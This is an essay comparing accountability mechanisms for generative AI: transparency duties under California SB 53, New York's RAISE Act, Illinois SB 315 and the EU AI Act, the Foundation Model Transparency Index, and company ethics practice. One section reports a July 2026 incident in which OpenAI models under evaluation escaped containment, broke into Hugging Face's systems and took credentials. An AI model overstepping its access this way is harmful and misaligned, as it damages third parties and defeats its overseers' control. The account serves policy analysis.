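# Accountability mechanisms for generative AI compared: transparency, ethical practice and oversight bodies

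## What accountability means when the product is a generative model

Generative AI includes models that produce text, images, code, audio or actions, and the products that companies build on them. Developers train the models and make them available, while deployers use them in a product, a service or their own work. These organisations make most of the decisions about generative AI, including what a model learns from, which dangers to test for, when to release it and what to do after something goes wrong. Those decisions affect people who had no say in them. Accountability mechanisms are arrangements that make developers and deployers explain what they do, answer questions about it and bear consequences. The main ones are public disclosure, ethical practice inside companies, incident reports to the authorities, independent audits, public oversight bodies and liability in court.

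None of these accountability mechanisms began with AI. Banks have auditors, airlines report near misses, and manufacturers have long had to answer in court for what they sell. Generative models strain all of these mechanisms. Seeing where requires a definition of accountability strict enough that some arrangements fail to meet it.

### An actor, a forum and a possible consequence

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He was writing about the institutions of the European Union, and he thought the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed to reserve it for a social relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit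 office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The definition excludes an actor that is free to give any account it likes, or none, because that actor is under no obligation. Bovens does allow the obligation to be informal (a press conference after a scandal) or even self-imposed (a voluntary audit). The definition also excludes a statement to the world at large, which has no particular forum, and an account that the forum can read but cannot question the actor about.

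Scholars disagreed about the last element. Some held that reporting, justifying and debating were enough. Bovens sided with those who wanted a possible sanction in the definition, because this possibility, whether or not anyone uses it, separates being held to account from handing over information. But he replaced "sanction" with the milder "consequences", because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anybody and still get people redress. The consequences can also come from someone other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament puts pressure on the minister. This matters a good deal for AI because many of the outsiders who examine models are researchers with no power over the company. On Bovens's account, they can still belong to an accountability relation, as long as somebody with power acts on their findings.

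Bovens wrote his definition with public officials in mind, and it fits private companies less well. He gives three main reasons for wanting accountability: it lets citizens control those who govern in their name, it checks concentrations of power, and it makes organisations learn from their failures. The first reason depends on delegation. Voters give power to representatives, who give it to ministers, who give it to civil servants, and each group answers to the one that gave it power. Nobody delegated power to AI developers, so the public has a claim to an account from them only where a law, a contract or the developer's own promise creates one. The other two reasons apply to companies more easily. The AI literature has nevertheless adopted the definition. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies bearing on accountability for large language models, which are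 generative models that produce text, and also defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum.

### Responsibility, transparency, explainability, liability

Chaturvedi and colleagues complain that writers treat accountability as interchangeable with transparency, explainability or liability. Writers treat responsibility the same way. Any of these four can exist without anyone having to answer to anyone else.

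People are responsible for something if it was their task or they did it. Suppose a product manager releases a companion chatbot to teenagers against a colleague's warning. She is responsible for the decision and to blame if it goes badly, but if nobody entitled to question her about it ever does, she has not had to account for it.

Transparency means making information available. A developer may publish a long system card (its report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards) and owe no reply to a reader who finds a gap in it. Bovens counts transparency only as a precondition of accountability, since forums need information.

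A system is explainable if people can work out why it produced a given output. Researchers might trace a false medical answer to the training documents behind it and publish their findings without anyone judging the company's decision to offer medical answers.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm caused to others. A company that settles a claim for an undisclosed sum, and admits and explains nothing, has met that duty without giving an account, so payment alone does not satisfy Bovens's definition. Liability is the most awkward of the four cases because courts are also among the strongest forums. A trial, with its evidence, questions and reasoned judgement, satisfies the definition better than almost anything else.

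Control is also closely related to accountability, but accountability in Bovens's sense requires the actor to answer after the fact. A rule that forbids a kind of training run, or a licence that a company must obtain before it sells anything, directs conduct in advance and need not involve any explanation. In practice the two overlap, as Bovens concedes, because an actor who expects questions later behaves differently now. Tests before release serve both purposes, since they may stop a dangerous product and they leave a record that someone can later use to question the developer.

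### What makes a generative model a hard case

Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) recall in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* that in the late 2010s firms mostly built AI systems for one purpose within one industry, so much of the damage stayed within that industry. The team that built the system was the obvious party to question, and the industry's rules supplied a standard. A general model may serve a hospital, a bank, a school and a fraudster at the same time. Its developer cannot foresee all these uses, and no single standard of conduct covers them. A forum must first decide whether it is asking how the model was made or whether it is fit for one of the many jobs that other people gave it.

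The outputs also vary. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Products commonly draw at random from that distribution instead of always taking the most likely token, so the same question can get different answers. Chaturvedi and colleagues give the example of a clinical question with ten sampled answers, of which seven agree in meaning, two agree on something else, and one matches no other. The entropy of this spread, −Σ p ln p over the shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, is about 0.80, where full agreement would give 0 and an even three-way split about 1.10. A deployer can treat high entropy as a warning that the answer is unreliable, but it won't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. Because outputs vary, one bad answer is weak evidence about anybody's conduct. A forum needs to know how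 often such answers occur, what checks the deployer ran, and where it set the threshold for passing an answer to a human reviewer, which Chaturvedi and colleagues rightly treat as a decision that somebody should have to justify.

Accountability also depends on whether developers could have prevented the errors. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite a proof that a model calibrated to its training data must produce falsehoods at or above a minimum rate, which depends on the share of facts that appear only once in those data. They conclude that society has to govern such errors rather than wait for them to disappear. The conclusion is sound for the models the proof covers, but a model that declines to answer when its confidence is low can get below that minimum. Developers influence how readily their models decline, so they remain accountable for choosing a design in which some errors are unavoidable.

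Accountability is also difficult because a generative model keeps changing after release. Developers change its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), safety filters and standing instructions, and deployers change the documents it searches and the prompts around it. Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running the following week. Percy and d'Avila Garcez add that companies revise frontier models, the most capable of their time, without a schedule set in advance, and that the owners have only a weak grasp of the new abilities and limits. Someone who investigates a chatbot's March answer in June may find that the March system is gone. A finding therefore has to refer to a dated version, and someone has to have kept that version.

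The strongest models may not be products. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and to have more capable systems internally than any they sell. They also expect developers to sometimes run these systems with fewer safeguards, since testing the limits of a model's capabilities may require it. If developers use these systems to speed up their own research, the gap between what insiders and outsiders know may grow. Customers, journalists and academic researchers provide much of the informal scrutiny of released models, but they ordinarily have no access to internal ones.

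The remaining difficulty is what Bovens, following the political theorist Dennis Thompson, calls the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a decision, outsiders struggle to tell who did what, and each participant can blame another. Bovens was describing a single organisation. A generative model involves separate companies, and outsiders rarely see the contracts between them. Suppose an assistant on a pharmacy's website gives a customer a dangerous dose. A data supplier sold a collection of texts that contained a wrong figure. The developer trained the model on that collection and tested whether it would help with bioweapons, but never whether it gave correct doses. A software firm added a search tool and a prompt, the pharmacy switched off the human check to save money, and the customer forgot to mention a second medicine. Each can say, perhaps truthfully, that the harm would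 not have happened without the others.

Bovens lists four ways a forum can deal with this problem. It can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member alike, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Courts and regulators often choose the first, because then they don't have to trace who did what inside the organisation. That helps within one company but doesn't settle which company should be held to account. Percy and d'Avila Garcez propose that each layer of the supply chain answer for its own contribution, with the developer passing documentation, test results and guarantees to those who build on the model. This presumes that someone can separate the contributions, but in the pharmacy case the dose resulted from all of them together.

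It also allows companies to shift the blame to whoever is closest to the harm. Percy and d'Avila Garcez themselves describe a scheme in which several chatbots give therapy and a human therapist takes over when one produces an output on a list of warning signs. The therapist is responsible for any failure but has little power to prevent it.

Percy and d'Avila Garcez think that sufficiently autonomous agents, models that take actions on their own, will need to answer for themselves much as human users do. A model can produce an explanation of its behaviour on request. But it owns nothing to pay with, and if a court ordered its withdrawal, it is unclear in what sense the model, rather than its owner, would suffer a consequence. For now, the actors on whom a forum can impose consequences are people and companies.

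### Five questions to ask of a mechanism

Bovens sorts accountability arrangements by asking to whom the actor answers, who the actor is, about what conduct, and why the actor answers at all, whether under compulsion or by choice. For generative AI a slightly different list works better:

1. Who must answer?
2. To whom?
3. About what?
4. On what proof?
5. With what consequence?

The problem of many hands makes it hard to establish "who" is accountable. "To whom" includes the forum's power to compel an account, so it also covers Bovens's "why". Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums. He notes that an organisation with several forums faces a problem of many eyes, because each wants different information and applies its own criteria, and their verdicts may differ.

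A developer can be held accountable for its procedures or for its product. A forum may ask whether the developer ran the tests it had promised, or whether the model is safe. A company that promised little testing can keep its promise and still release an unsafe model.

Bovens's four questions don't include a separate one about proof, but one is needed here because the developer holds the evidence. It has the weights, the logs and the full test results, and unless outsiders have a legal power to demand them, it chooses what they see. An account that the forum must take on trust is worth much less than one it can check. Consequences range from embarrassment and lost contracts to fines, damages and the loss of permission to sell.

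When a developer voluntarily publishes a blog post about an accident, it addresses no one in particular, chooses what to disclose, offers only its own word as support, and risks some bad press. A lawsuit over the same accident, in which a judge can order the developer to produce its records, is slower but appears stronger in all these respects.

### Whom the main laws cover

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, all with nearly the same threshold for who is covered. California's SB 53 came first and has been in force since January 1, 2026. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in the legislative archive AGORA, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages. A frontier developer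 is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Smaller ones must still provide a basic report on each new model they release and tell the state about any critical safety incident, which the law limits to a few grave kinds of event.

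New York's RAISE Act also uses both figures, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats part of California's statement of intent almost word for word.

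The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and the law adds a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same revenue threshold of 500 million dollars. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits do not apply until January 1, 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers of such models will operate in those states anyway. That description is fair for companies of that size, but the laws make the developer answerable and set no such standard for the rest of the supply chain, including the software firm and the pharmacy in the example above.

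The definitions in SB 53 also show how hard it is to write a law for models that keep changing and are partly hidden from the public. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, but a large developer's own framework describes how the company decides what counts as substantial. The statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company never triggers a public report of its own. Other provisions cover internal use. The framework must address the catastrophic risks it poses, and large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

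The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies more broadly. Its duties for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can serve many different tasks, bind any provider (the Act's word for a developer) that places such a model on the EU market, regardless of where the company is based or how much it earns. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Heavier duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act also places duties on deployers for uses it classes as high-risk. But its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so the Act has a gap of its own in covering internal systems.

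### The breach of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI models under internal evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had gained unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not know which model was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) identified the models as its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released.

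Hugging Face followed with a technical reconstruction on July 27, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Fortune (2026) put the report at 23 pages. On July 28 OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype, never meant for the public, and that the models had also used four accounts on four other services. The next day it said that two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour. Hugging Face corrected its statements about third parties on July 30. OpenAI's own 37-page technical report appeared on August 26 with a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

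That is a good deal of explanation, but it is doubtful that anyone could have demanded much of it. Arnold and Llerena argue that the state laws may not have obliged OpenAI to report the breach, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) found no regime in force that required public disclosure of such events. When KQED published its report in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had told the public of a failure to contain a model. Outsiders could not find out whether the others had no failures to report or had kept quiet about them.

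## Transparency: what developers disclose and to whom

OpenAI largely decided for itself how much to tell the public about the July breach, and when. Until recently, most of what outsiders knew about generative models was what developers chose to disclose. Since August 2025, laws in the European Union and the United States have begun to require some of this disclosure. Transparency includes both voluntary and compulsory disclosure. Requiring disclosure costs governments less than setting up a regulator, which may be why the AI Act and all three state laws require some. But disclosure only makes information available, and its effects depend on who receives the information and what they can do with it.

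### Subjects and audiences

A developer can disclose where its training data came from, how the model performed in tests, what dangers those tests revealed, how people use the model, and how the company conducts itself. It can also label content as AI-generated. A novelist who suspects that a developer copied her books cares about the training data, while a voter watching a video of a candidate cares about the label. Companies that are open about one subject are often silent about another, so calling a company transparent means little without saying what it is transparent about.

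Developers may disclose information to the public, to a model's users (including businesses that build products on it), to vetted researchers or to an authority. Vetted researchers see information under agreed conditions, as METR and Redwood Research did after the July breach. An authority may receive documents that nobody else sees. The choice of audience matters because a detail that is useful to one audience can be dangerous in the hands of another. For example, testers need to know which prompts other testers have found that make a model help with a pathogen, but the public is better off without them.

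### System cards and the reports that states require

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2019) proposed that each trained model come with a short document explaining its intended use and how well it worked for different groups of people. Frontier developers' system cards grew out of this proposal, but they are much longer and also cover dangerous capabilities and safeguards. They began as a voluntary practice, and each developer chose what to include.

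SB 53 added disclosure duties for frontier developers in California, which are now in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Every frontier developer that deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report with seven items, most of them basic product information: the developer's website, a way for a person to contact it, the release date, the languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their safety frameworks. Developers can comply by including all the required information in a system card.

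The law changed little about the system cards of a company that already published good ones, but the company can no longer stop publishing them. It also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. The law sets few requirements for the quality of disclosures. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks.

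New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties without enough detail. She signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk (2026). The amendments bring the state into line with California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly adopted California's wording on transparency reports almost unchanged. Illinois also requires large developers to file an ownership statement with the state's emergency management agency and renew it every year, Davis Wright Tremaine report.

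None of these reports has to describe the training data, but a separate Californian law requires that disclosure and also covers much smaller developers. According to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), developers of generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians must post documentation about the data they trained on.

### Documents and labels under the AI Act

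The AI Act requires different disclosures for different audiences. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on matters such as the model's design, training and testing, and give it to the AI Office (the European Commission's supervisor for such models) or national authorities on request. The provider must also give a separate set of information to companies that build the model into their own products, and publish a summary of the training content using a template from the AI Office. A voluntary code of practice encourages providers to consider publishing more of their documentation. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, one of the code's copyright measures commits signatories to publishing information that authors and publishers can use to identify the company's web crawlers.

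The labels come under Article 50. Providers must tell people they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and inform anyone they expose to an emotion-recognition system. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that these duties apply whether or not a system counts as high-risk, and that the amending law of July 2026 left them in place when it postponed most of the high-risk duties until December 2027. Text on matters of public interest also needs a clear label if a model generated or altered it, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) sets out.

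Besides these visible notices, providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has published a voluntary code for this too, and enforcement for companies that sign it will focus on whether they follow it (European Commission, 2026, *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice*).

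| Instrument | Subject | Audience | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Tests, risks, safeguards | Public | Voluntary, but can serve as a state report |
| California transparency report | Basic facts; risk summaries from large developers | Public | January 1, 2026 |
| New York transparency report | Much the same | Public | January 1, 2027 |
| California training-data documentation | Training data | Public | January 1, 2026 |
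| EU training-data summary | Training data | Public | August 2, 2025 (older models: August 2, 2027) |
| EU technical documentation | Design, training, tests | Authorities; a separate set for companies building on the model | August 2, 2025 (older models: August 2, 2027) |
| EU chatbot notices and deepfake labels | Involvement of AI | People who use the system or see its output | August 2, 2026 |
| EU machine-readable marks | Origin of the output | Detection software | August 2, 2026 (older systems: December 2, 2026) |

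### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other American universities have tried to measure how much developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. ("Foundation model" means roughly what the AI Act calls a general-purpose model.) Each indicator is a yes-or-no question with a written standard for what earns a yes, and each yes is worth one point. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including its tests, risks and release. The other 36 concern what happens afterwards, from usage policies to the number of users.

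Two members of the team independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their scores and could correct or add to what they had disclosed, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

A company earns a point for disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice is good. For instance, one indicator is whether the developer discloses its policy on legal action against outsiders who test its models in good faith. As the indicator is worded, a developer could earn the point by disclosing a hostile policy. A developer can also earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier who has it. IBM's score of 95, the highest in any edition, therefore doesn't show that its models are the safest.

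The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The team's summary, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, treats the latest change as a fall in transparency but cautions that the criteria changed. That caution deserves more weight than the title gives it. Only nine indicators stayed the same between the last two editions, 55 were new, and several of the others became stricter. The list of companies also changed. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney entered with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14. The nine companies also scored in 2024 averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for nearly half of the apparent drop. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to write their own reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and companies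 that do so score higher.

Still, some of the fall is real. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. Fewer companies now describe the stages of training. Disclosure is low and has probably declined somewhat, but the 17-point gap between the two averages is a poor measure of how much.

The gaps between subjects are better evidence because they do not depend on comparing editions. Companies earned 15% of the points for the properties of their training data (its size, languages and subject matter), 25% for usage data and 26% for computing power, compared with 69% for usage policies. Only IBM named the sources of the data it licenses. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact. No company gave detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. Twelve companies published tests of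 what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

Stanford HAI attributes these differences to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency, since no industry-wide incentive seems to explain them. IBM shows that near-complete disclosure is possible, but openness is probably an easier choice for IBM than for OpenAI, because a company far from the frontier has fewer secrets worth keeping. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, and Wan and colleagues find that companies are most secretive about computing power for the models that outsiders believe used the most of it.

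### From disclosure to better conduct

Transparency might be worth having for its own sake, on the ground that people have a right to know. As a mechanism of accountability it has to do more, and the argument that it does rests on four premises:

1. The disclosure is true and relevant.
2. Someone competent to judge it reads it.
3. That reader can act on it in a way that matters to the developer.
4. The developer changes its conduct.

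Each premise depends on the ones before it. If each of the four had an 80% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the whole chain would have about a 41% chance (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). But disclosure can help even without the whole chain. A developer that expects competent readers may improve its practices before it publishes anything, and managers can learn from the facts collected for a report. The 2024 index led some companies to set up internal procedures for gathering such information.

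Disclosures need to be both true and relevant. California's ban on false statements gives developers a reason to be truthful, though an official who suspects a falsehood has to prove it with evidence that the developer holds. Relevance is harder to ensure, because a published test result can be accurate and still mislead. A model that was trained on the test questions may score well without having the ability being tested. To rule this out, a reader needs to know how much the training data and the test overlap, and Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately discloses this. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat their capability tests.

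Disclosures can also be too vague to be useful. Under the index's older rules, a company could earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation". Many developers publish a model card or technical report, but in 2025 six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Models also change after their reports are published. In *Seeing without Knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) count this among the limits of transparency, because a view of a system at one moment may not hold for the next.

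Ananny and Crawford's central point is that seeing inside a system is different from understanding it. Generative models are an unusually clear example. A developer that releases a model's weights has in one sense shown everything, but the weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them what the model will do. Developers that release weights do disclose more about other subjects on average. In the 2025 index, the five that released weights had a higher average score than the eight that did not, overall and in each of the three groups of indicators. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which all release weights, finished in the bottom half.

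Even plain documents are hard to read thoroughly. For six companies that did not write their own reports, Wan and colleagues compared their search for published information with that of an AI agent built on Claude 4. On average, the agent found additional information on 13 indicators per company and missed what the humans had found on eight. A paid team of specialists had therefore overlooked public information on about an eighth of its questions after weeks of work, and an ordinary reader has little chance of finding it all. Agents may make such reading much less work, which would strengthen the case for publishing long documents, but this one also returned irrelevant material that only an expert could weed out.

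*Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls the machine-readable marks "Machine-Only Transparency" because someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark without a detector. This is a fair criticism of the marks on their own, but a platform could use them to add a visible label, and the Act separately requires visible labels for deepfakes.

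**A reader who can act.** Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) give the best general account of when disclosure works, in *Full Disclosure*, a study of eighteen disclosure policies in the United States and elsewhere. They found that disclosure changes behaviour when the information becomes part of the routines by which people already make decisions, and when the organisations that disclose notice the resulting choices and respond. One of their examples is the letter grade that restaurants in Los Angeles must post after a hygiene inspection. Diners see it at the door, understand it at once and can eat elsewhere, and the owner notices the empty tables. (How much the grades achieved is less certain than it once seemed. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined an influential estimate that they had cut hospital admissions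 for food poisoning by a fifth, and it did not hold up.)

Business customers are the best placed to act on what AI developers disclose. They compare suppliers, carry some of the risk if a model fails, and can take a large contract elsewhere. The index is consistent with this, since the four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the sample is so small and Amazon scored well below the other three business-focused developers.

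Other readers are less able to act on what developers disclose. A hospital patient whose doctor relies on a model did not choose it and cannot cancel the subscription. Someone who learns from a system card that a model might help to make a weapon gains no protection by switching to a competitor's model, because the danger comes from other people's use. Ananny and Crawford warn that transparency without power behind it can lose its purpose, and catastrophic risk is a clear instance. Disclosures about that risk have to reach somebody with authority over the developer, but the state laws give officials only limited grounds to act on what they read. Officials can penalise a large developer that breaks its own safety framework or lies about it, but a developer that truthfully reports weak safeguards has met its reporting duty. California's legislators seem to have known this. In the text of SB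 53 reproduced by AGORA, they declare their intent to create more transparency but add that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care".

The index offers some evidence that outside attention leads companies to disclose more. In 2024, every company that the team had also assessed the year before published something new, and the companies assessed that year disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Something similar happened with the security of model weights. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had made security promises to the Biden administration had published nothing about keeping them. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the index described their security measures, in some cases because of the index.

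However, these are changes in what companies disclose, and we can infer little from them about whether any company stored its weights more securely or tested more carefully as a result. They were also fragile, as the drop in participation a year later shows. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. This is roughly what one would expect from Fung, Graham and Weil's work when few customers base their choices on the score.

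A disclosure duty can discourage testing. California requires large developers to summarise the risk assessments they carry out under their own frameworks, so a company that tests less has less to report and gives journalists less to quote against it.

### What disclosure costs

Developers most often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. This is plausible for training methods and computing power, in which they have invested heavily and which they may see as their main advantage over competitors. It is less convincing for training data, because developers have another reason to keep it secret. Several face copyright suits, and a list of sources would help the plaintiffs. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive is behind a trade-secret claim. California lets developers redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national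 security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Security justifies some secrecy, since a detailed account of a safeguard helps people who want to defeat it, but it justifies less than companies sometimes claim. Wan and colleagues argue that a developer can outline how it protects its weights with little or no loss of security. They note that Anthropic and Google do so, though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Privacy is mainly a reason to withhold data about use. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and their marriages, and nobody should publish those conversations. Publishing summaries instead avoids much of the problem. Anthropic has published findings drawn from a million consumer conversations, which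 makes it harder for other developers to argue that privacy rules out any disclosure about use.

Disclosure also takes work. The index team gave companies four weeks to prepare their reports, with up to two more on request, because the information was scattered across departments and someone had to clear it for release. One company declined to take part, saying its staff were too busy. That burden is small for a company with revenues above $500 million, and the state laws require little of other companies. The AI Act covers many more companies, and the EU has begun to reduce its requirements. The July amendments reduced the information that a provider must enter in a public database when it judges that its own system poses no significant risk. This saves providers time, but it gives outsiders less information for checking a judgement that the provider has an interest in making.

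Ananny and Crawford identify a subtler problem. An organisation can, even deliberately, disclose so much that the important parts are hard to find. SB 53 lists topics but sets no standard for what a developer writes about them, so a company can cover every topic at length and commit itself to very little. This may be worse than disclosing nothing, because readers who see a thick report tend to assume that somebody has looked into the matter. Stricter scoring is one remedy. Wan and colleagues now give the point for capabilities only to a company that lists the specific ones it trained for. A legislature could write its requirements the same way, though a precise list would soon go out of date.

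### Telling only the authority

Most of these drawbacks arise because the disclosure is public, so a developer might reasonably propose to tell an authority in confidence instead. An authority can read trade secrets without competing with the company, study the dangerous test results that a system card has to leave out, and hire people who understand both. Unlike most readers of a system card, it may also have powers to act. Developers might well be franker, too, if they did not expect their words to be published. California already uses confidential disclosure for the risks of models in internal use, with large developers sending regular summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, and the EU uses it for technical documentation.

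One objection to confidential disclosure is that the public cannot check the authority that receives it. Nobody outside will know if the Office of Emergency Services files a worrying summary unread, or if an agency lacks the staff to understand what it reads or has grown too friendly with the companies it deals with. Citizens have to trust that the agency is competent. In Bovens's terms, the authority is a forum for the developer, but it is also an actor that must account for its own conduct to a legislature and, through it, to voters. It can say little about that conduct if everything it knows is secret.

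Neither side's argument seems to me to require a choice between full disclosure and none. The law could give the two audiences different versions of the same document, and California's rule on redactions comes close to that. The public sees where text was redacted and learns roughly why. But the developer keeps the full text, and the section on transparency reports does not require it to send a copy to anyone.

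## Ethical practice: company principles, review teams and safety frameworks

A developer can disclose only what its own staff have looked for. They choose which dangers to test for, how bad a result must be before it delays a launch, and who may object. Ethical practice means the principles, review procedures and internal rules that a company adopts to guide these choices. Such self-imposed duties can satisfy Bovens's definition of accountability, but they are weakest on consequences, because the company can usually rewrite a rule, waive it or decide that it doesn't apply.

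### From principles to frameworks

A company's self-imposed rule is more binding when it specifies what the company will do and when managers can't easily overrule the people who apply it. Statements of principle are the weakest by both criteria. Most are too general for anyone to prove a breach, and even the specific ones last only as long as management wants them. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out work on weapons, but Google deleted that passage in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of leading developers, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

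Professional codes bind individual engineers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, can expel members who break its code of ethics, but nobody needs to be a member to train a model. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether reminding people of the code changes their decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios that each required an ethical decision about software. They told some participants to consider the ACM code and compared their answers with a control group's. The instruction had no observed effect.

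The experiment can't rule out a small effect. With 168 people in two equal groups, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations and could easily miss a smaller one. Participants also responded to stories rather than making decisions at work, and a few minutes with a code is very different from years of training under one. But most people who build AI models are in much the same position as the participants, since they may have read a code once and they lose nothing by ignoring it.

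An impact assessment is more demanding because it concerns a particular system. Before launch, a team writes down whom the system could harm, how badly, and what the company will do about it. Companies that use generative AI can follow the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency, or seek certification under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. *Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations* (Joshi, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) reviews these and similar schemes. It finds that many leave unclear who must implement, monitor and evaluate the measures, and that companies lack practical tools for judging models they buy from a vendor.

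Both gaps would matter to the pharmacy whose assistant gave a customer a dangerous dose. If the pharmacy had assessed the removal of the human check, someone would have had to write down the risk of wrong doses, and a court could later question that person about it. But the pharmacy would have had to rely on the developer's claim about how often the model gets a dose wrong, and it could have accepted the risk anyway.

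Some companies have an internal team review planned launches. Unless that team can veto a launch, it has to persuade the managers who want to go ahead. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees struggled to get their recommendations adopted in organisations focused on product launches, and they lost contacts and knowledge in frequent reorganisations. Twenty-five interviews can't show how common these problems are, but they suggest that a formal veto offers little protection if management can dissolve the team that holds it.

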